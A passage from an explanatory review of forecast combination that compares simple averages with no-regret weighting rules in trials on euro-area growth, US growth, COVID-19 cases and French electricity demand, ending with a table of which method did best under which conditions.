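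The extra error grows with the number of forecasters. With N forecasters there are N − 1 free weights, and under the same assumptions the extra error is m(N − 1)/(T − N), where m is the lowest possible error and T is the number of quarters. For 21 forecasters and 35 quarters this is 1.43m, so the estimated blend's error would be nearly two and a half times the lowest possible.

The weights of a no-regret rule are less noisy. They start out equal, they can't go negative, and they don't depend on estimated correlations. But they react to past losses, which gains little when the forecasters are almost equally good. Fixed weights can improve on equal weights by at most (b − a)²/(4D), however the selector chooses them.

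*From Many Models, One* describes a further explanation by Elliott and Liao (2026). Under restrictions on the error covariances that match what economists observe, even perfectly known optimal weights may do little better than equal ones. When they do much better, it is mostly because they drop some forecasters and average the rest.

### A survey with 21 forecasters

The figures of 21 forecasters and 35 quarters come from *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (Su, 2021), which uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Several earlier studies had found the simple average hard to beat on this survey. The target is annual euro-area growth, forecast six to eight months ahead, from the first quarter of 2012 to the third quarter of 2020. Su kept the 21 forecasters who never missed two quarters in a row and filled each remaining gap with the average of the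 others' forecasts.

These forecasters are nearly interchangeable because their error variances are similar and the correlations between their errors are around 0.995. If all the variances were equal, the average of all 21 forecasts would have a mean squared error only about 0.5% lower than a single forecaster's. A regression of growth on the forecasts is also numerically unstable. Its condition number is 31,112, and values between 30 and 100 already indicate a problem.

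Su's method has two stages:

1. For every size c from 1 to 21, form a committee of c forecasters. A ridge regression on the last 16 quarters chooses the members and their weights, with a penalty for moving away from the equal weight 1/c.
2. Combine the 21 committee forecasts by exponential weights with a falling learning rate, using losses that arrive two quarters late.

One of the committees contains everybody, at weights close to equal, so the method can hardly do much worse than the simple average in the long run. Regret per quarter is guaranteed to be at most 3B√(ln 21/T), where B is the largest committee loss, provided the selector has guessed B correctly beforehand. The test ran for 16 quarters, from the fourth quarter of 2016 to the third quarter of 2020, which gives a bound of 1.3B. This is uninformative, since regret per quarter cannot exceed B anyway. Reducing the bound to 0.1B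 would take about 2,700 quarters, or 685 years.

The method and the simple average performed almost equally until the first quarter of 2020, but the method did better in the pandemic recession that followed. The paper dates the change to the second quarter of 2021, although its data end in 2020. Exponential weights applied directly to the 21 forecasters also beat the simple average in the recession, but by less. Losses rose sharply for all of these methods when the pandemic began.

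Su did no significance test, arguing that the available tests need a larger sample. The advantage over the simple average comes from two or three quarters of a single, very unusual recession, so it is weak evidence for the method. The calm years are better evidence that starting near equal weights barely reduces accuracy.

### A thousand models of US growth

In *From Many Models, One*, three economists get the opposite result from pools they built themselves. They forecast quarterly US growth one quarter ahead, over 48 quarters, from 33 monthly and daily series. Each pool has 1,000 echo state networks, which are neural networks whose random internal connections stay fixed, so only the final layer needs training. In the simplest pools, the networks differ only in their random connections. In others, they also differ in how fast they forget (the leak rate), how strongly training limits the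 final layer's weights (the ridge penalty), or both. Applying these four kinds of variation to four network designs gives 16 pools.

The next table gives the results for the design that did best, as mean squared error relative to always forecasting the historical average.

| Method | Random connections only | Leak rate and ridge penalty also vary |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.730 | 0.832 |
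| Weights inverse to recent error | 0.727 | 0.802 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 0.686 | 0.603 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Following the leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |

A standard autoregression scored 0.758. A single network with carefully chosen settings scored 0.682, which was better than the simple average of 1,000 networks of the same design.

The two columns show that variety in the pool made the simple average worse but improved the rules that could find good networks. About a fifth of the networks in the second pool have such a strong penalty that their forecasts collapse towards zero, and the simple average has to include them. The rest of the pool includes some very good networks, which those rules could find.

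Following the leader had the lowest error in both columns, although it has no worst-case guarantee. Its results ranged from 0.465 to 0.907 over all 16 pools, and it lost to the simple average in two of them. AdaHedge ranged from 0.484 to 0.711 and beat the simple average in all 16, so it is the safer choice for someone with only one pool and one attempt.

The authors also prove that if the losses are independent over time and one forecaster is better than all others by an expected margin Δ, the regret of both following the leader and exponential weights with a falling rate stays bounded, however many periods are forecast. For 1,000 forecasters and Δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 7,100 for following the leader and 1,200 for exponential weights. Regret over 48 quarters cannot exceed 48 in any case, so the theorem does not explain the good results. Those results did hold up when the authors drew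 new random pools and when they clipped the largest losses before computing weights. But 48 squared errors are few, and it would take a trial on another country or period to show how far the results depend on this one.

### Three waves of COVID-19

In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) forecast daily US case numbers in three waves between June 2020 and October 2021, using ten models that ranged from epidemic equations to simple trend methods. The models and the weights each used either the last 10 days or a longer period of 30 to 80 days, and the forecasts ran 5, 10 or 30 days ahead, which gave 12 settings. The main score was the weighted interval score, a proper loss that adds up the widths of several prediction intervals and penalties for outcomes outside them.

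| Method | Mean interval score | Root mean squared error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Settings won against the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, random pick | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% | 6 of 12 |
| Exp3, weighted average | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Weights inverse to past score | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% | 6 of 12 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% | 6 of 12 |
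| Simple average | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% | – |
| Yesterday's number | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% | 5 of 12 |

Exp3 with random picks had an interval score 3.7% lower than the simple average, but its point forecasts were worse. Most of the gain probably came from the random picking rather than from learning, because the simple average's intervals were too narrow and picking a model at random for each day and each simulated path widens them. In a sensitivity check, a rule that ignored past scores and picked models completely at random had an interval score of 24,642, more than three quarters of the way from the simple average to Exp3. A rule that picked at random half the time and otherwise took the model with the lowest past error reached 23,850, so past scores did help somewhat.

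The design also put the adaptive rules at a disadvantage. Exp3 is meant for selectors who see only the chosen forecaster's loss, but here all ten losses were known. With ten days of data, the learning rate was 0.21. When Exp3 happened to pick the first day's best model, that model's weight jumped from 10% to 49%. Ordinary exponential weights would have used all ten losses and shifted weight far more smoothly.

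Another limitation is that the losses measured how well each model fitted the days used to train it, rather than how well it forecast new ones, because the windows were too short to refit the models every day. A flexible model can fit the past closely but forecast badly, and regret guarantees don't cover the difference. Karami and colleagues acknowledge this. They also used the final case numbers, whereas a health office would have had figures still subject to revision.

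The simple average did not rank first in any of the 12 settings. Exponential smoothing, which forecasts a constant level, ranked first in five of the six settings with 10-day windows. In the six settings with longer windows, Exp3's weighted average ranked first in three and a trend method ranked first in the other three.

### What goes into the pool

The squared loss of a blend is the weighted average loss of its members minus the spread of their forecasts, so a selector can improve a blend by choosing forecasters that are more accurate, or equally accurate ones that disagree more. The India trial shows how useful disagreement can be. FGN scored 1.015 and FCN3 scored 0.583, yet these were the two models whose removal hurt the mixture most.

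Whether a weak but different forecaster improves a combined forecast depends on the weight it gets. Suppose a simple average of four forecasters has a mean squared error of 1.5. A fifth forecaster has an error of 2.5, and its mean squared difference from that average is 1.2. Giving the fifth forecaster a weight of 8% lowers the combined error to 1.492. A simple average of all five gives it 20%, which raises the error to 1.508. In general, adding a forecaster to a simple average of N others reduces the error only if the new forecaster's mean squared error exceeds the average's by less than N/(N + 1) times the mean squared difference between them. A selector can check this condition on past data.

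Gaillard and Goude, in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, studied how to build a good pool when only a few models exist. They had three models of French electricity demand that work in very different ways. They trained them on data up to August 2011 and tested them on 244 days up to June 2012, in half-hour steps. Then they made new forecasters out of the old ones by four methods:

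- They retrained each model on random samples of the training days, 20 times.
- They retrained each model with extra weight on certain days, such as warm ones or cold ones.
- They split one model in two, with one part for weather and calendar effects and another that corrects the result from the last 30 days.
- They trained models to make up for another model's errors. If the first model forecast 50 gigawatts and demand was 52, the new model's target was 54, so that an equal blend would be exactly right.

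None of the new forecasters was significantly better than the best of the original three, which had a root mean squared error of 744 megawatts. The next table gives the blends' errors in megawatts, where differences below about 10 are within the noise.

| Pool | Forecasters | Best fixed mixture in hindsight | ML-Poly | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3 | 629 | 626 | 638 |
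| With random samples | 63 | 601 | 612 | 629 |
| With weighted days | 27 | 604 | 602 | 613 |
| With the split model | 4 | 596 | 605 | 605 |
| With error-correcting models | 48 | 543 | 588 | 578 |
| All | 133 | 521 | 565 | 557 |

Blending the three original models reduced the forecast error by more than 100 megawatts, and adding the new forecasters reduced it by another 60 to 80. The number of forecasters added was a poor guide to the benefit. One split model helped about as much as 24 forecasters trained on weighted days, and at least as much as 60 near-copies. The forecasters trained on warm or cold days often did poorly alone, even on the days they were meant for, but they still improved the blend.

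A larger pool also makes the best mixture harder to find. With three forecasters, ML-Poly did as well as the best fixed mixture, but with 133 its error was 44 megawatts higher than that mixture's. When Gaillard and Goude added forecasters one at a time, always taking the one that helped most, ML-Poly's error fell to about 545 megawatts with somewhere between 15 and 90 of them. They chose the forecasters using the test data, so a real-time selection couldn't have matched this result, but it suggests that dropping the least useful forecasters would help.

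The paper's tables don't include the simple average of the pool, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from weighting. Because ML-Poly and ridge regression weight the pool quite differently, the paper also combines their two blended forecasts. The simple average of the two had an error of 541 megawatts, while combining them with a no-regret rule gave about 548. The difference is within the noise, but the two forecasts were almost equally good, so there was nothing left to gain by learning weights.

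In France, too, the blend's error fell as the pool grew. Adding the corrected models helped most. Adding the ensemble's quantiles, which are biased on purpose, slightly improved two of the rules, made no difference to ML-Poly and made ML-Prod slightly worse.

### Which method has done best, and where

| Conditions | What did best | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Few rounds, forecasters nearly alike, no crisis | Simple average, level with a no-regret rule that starts near it | Euro-area growth, 2016 to 2019, Su |
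| The same forecasters in a sudden recession | No-regret rule over committees with nearly equal weights, on two or three quarters of evidence | Euro-area growth, 2020, Su |
| Years of daily scores, lasting differences in quality | No-regret rule that competes with the best fixed mixture | French temperatures, Pfitzner and colleagues |
| A pool with many poor members that nobody has removed | No-regret rule, with the simple average far behind | US growth, *From Many Models, One* |
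| Several years of past forecasts for training, then live scores | Trained combiner as one member of a no-regret pool, but not alone | Indian temperatures, Dhanuka and colleagues |
| Ten days of data and a fast-changing target | A single smoothing method, with no clear winner among the blends | US COVID-19 cases, Karami and colleagues |
| A large pool built from a few different models | Ridge regression or ML-Poly, not tested against the simple average | French electricity, Gaillard and Goude |
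| Two good blends to combine | Simple average, by a margin within the noise | French electricity, Gaillard and Goude |
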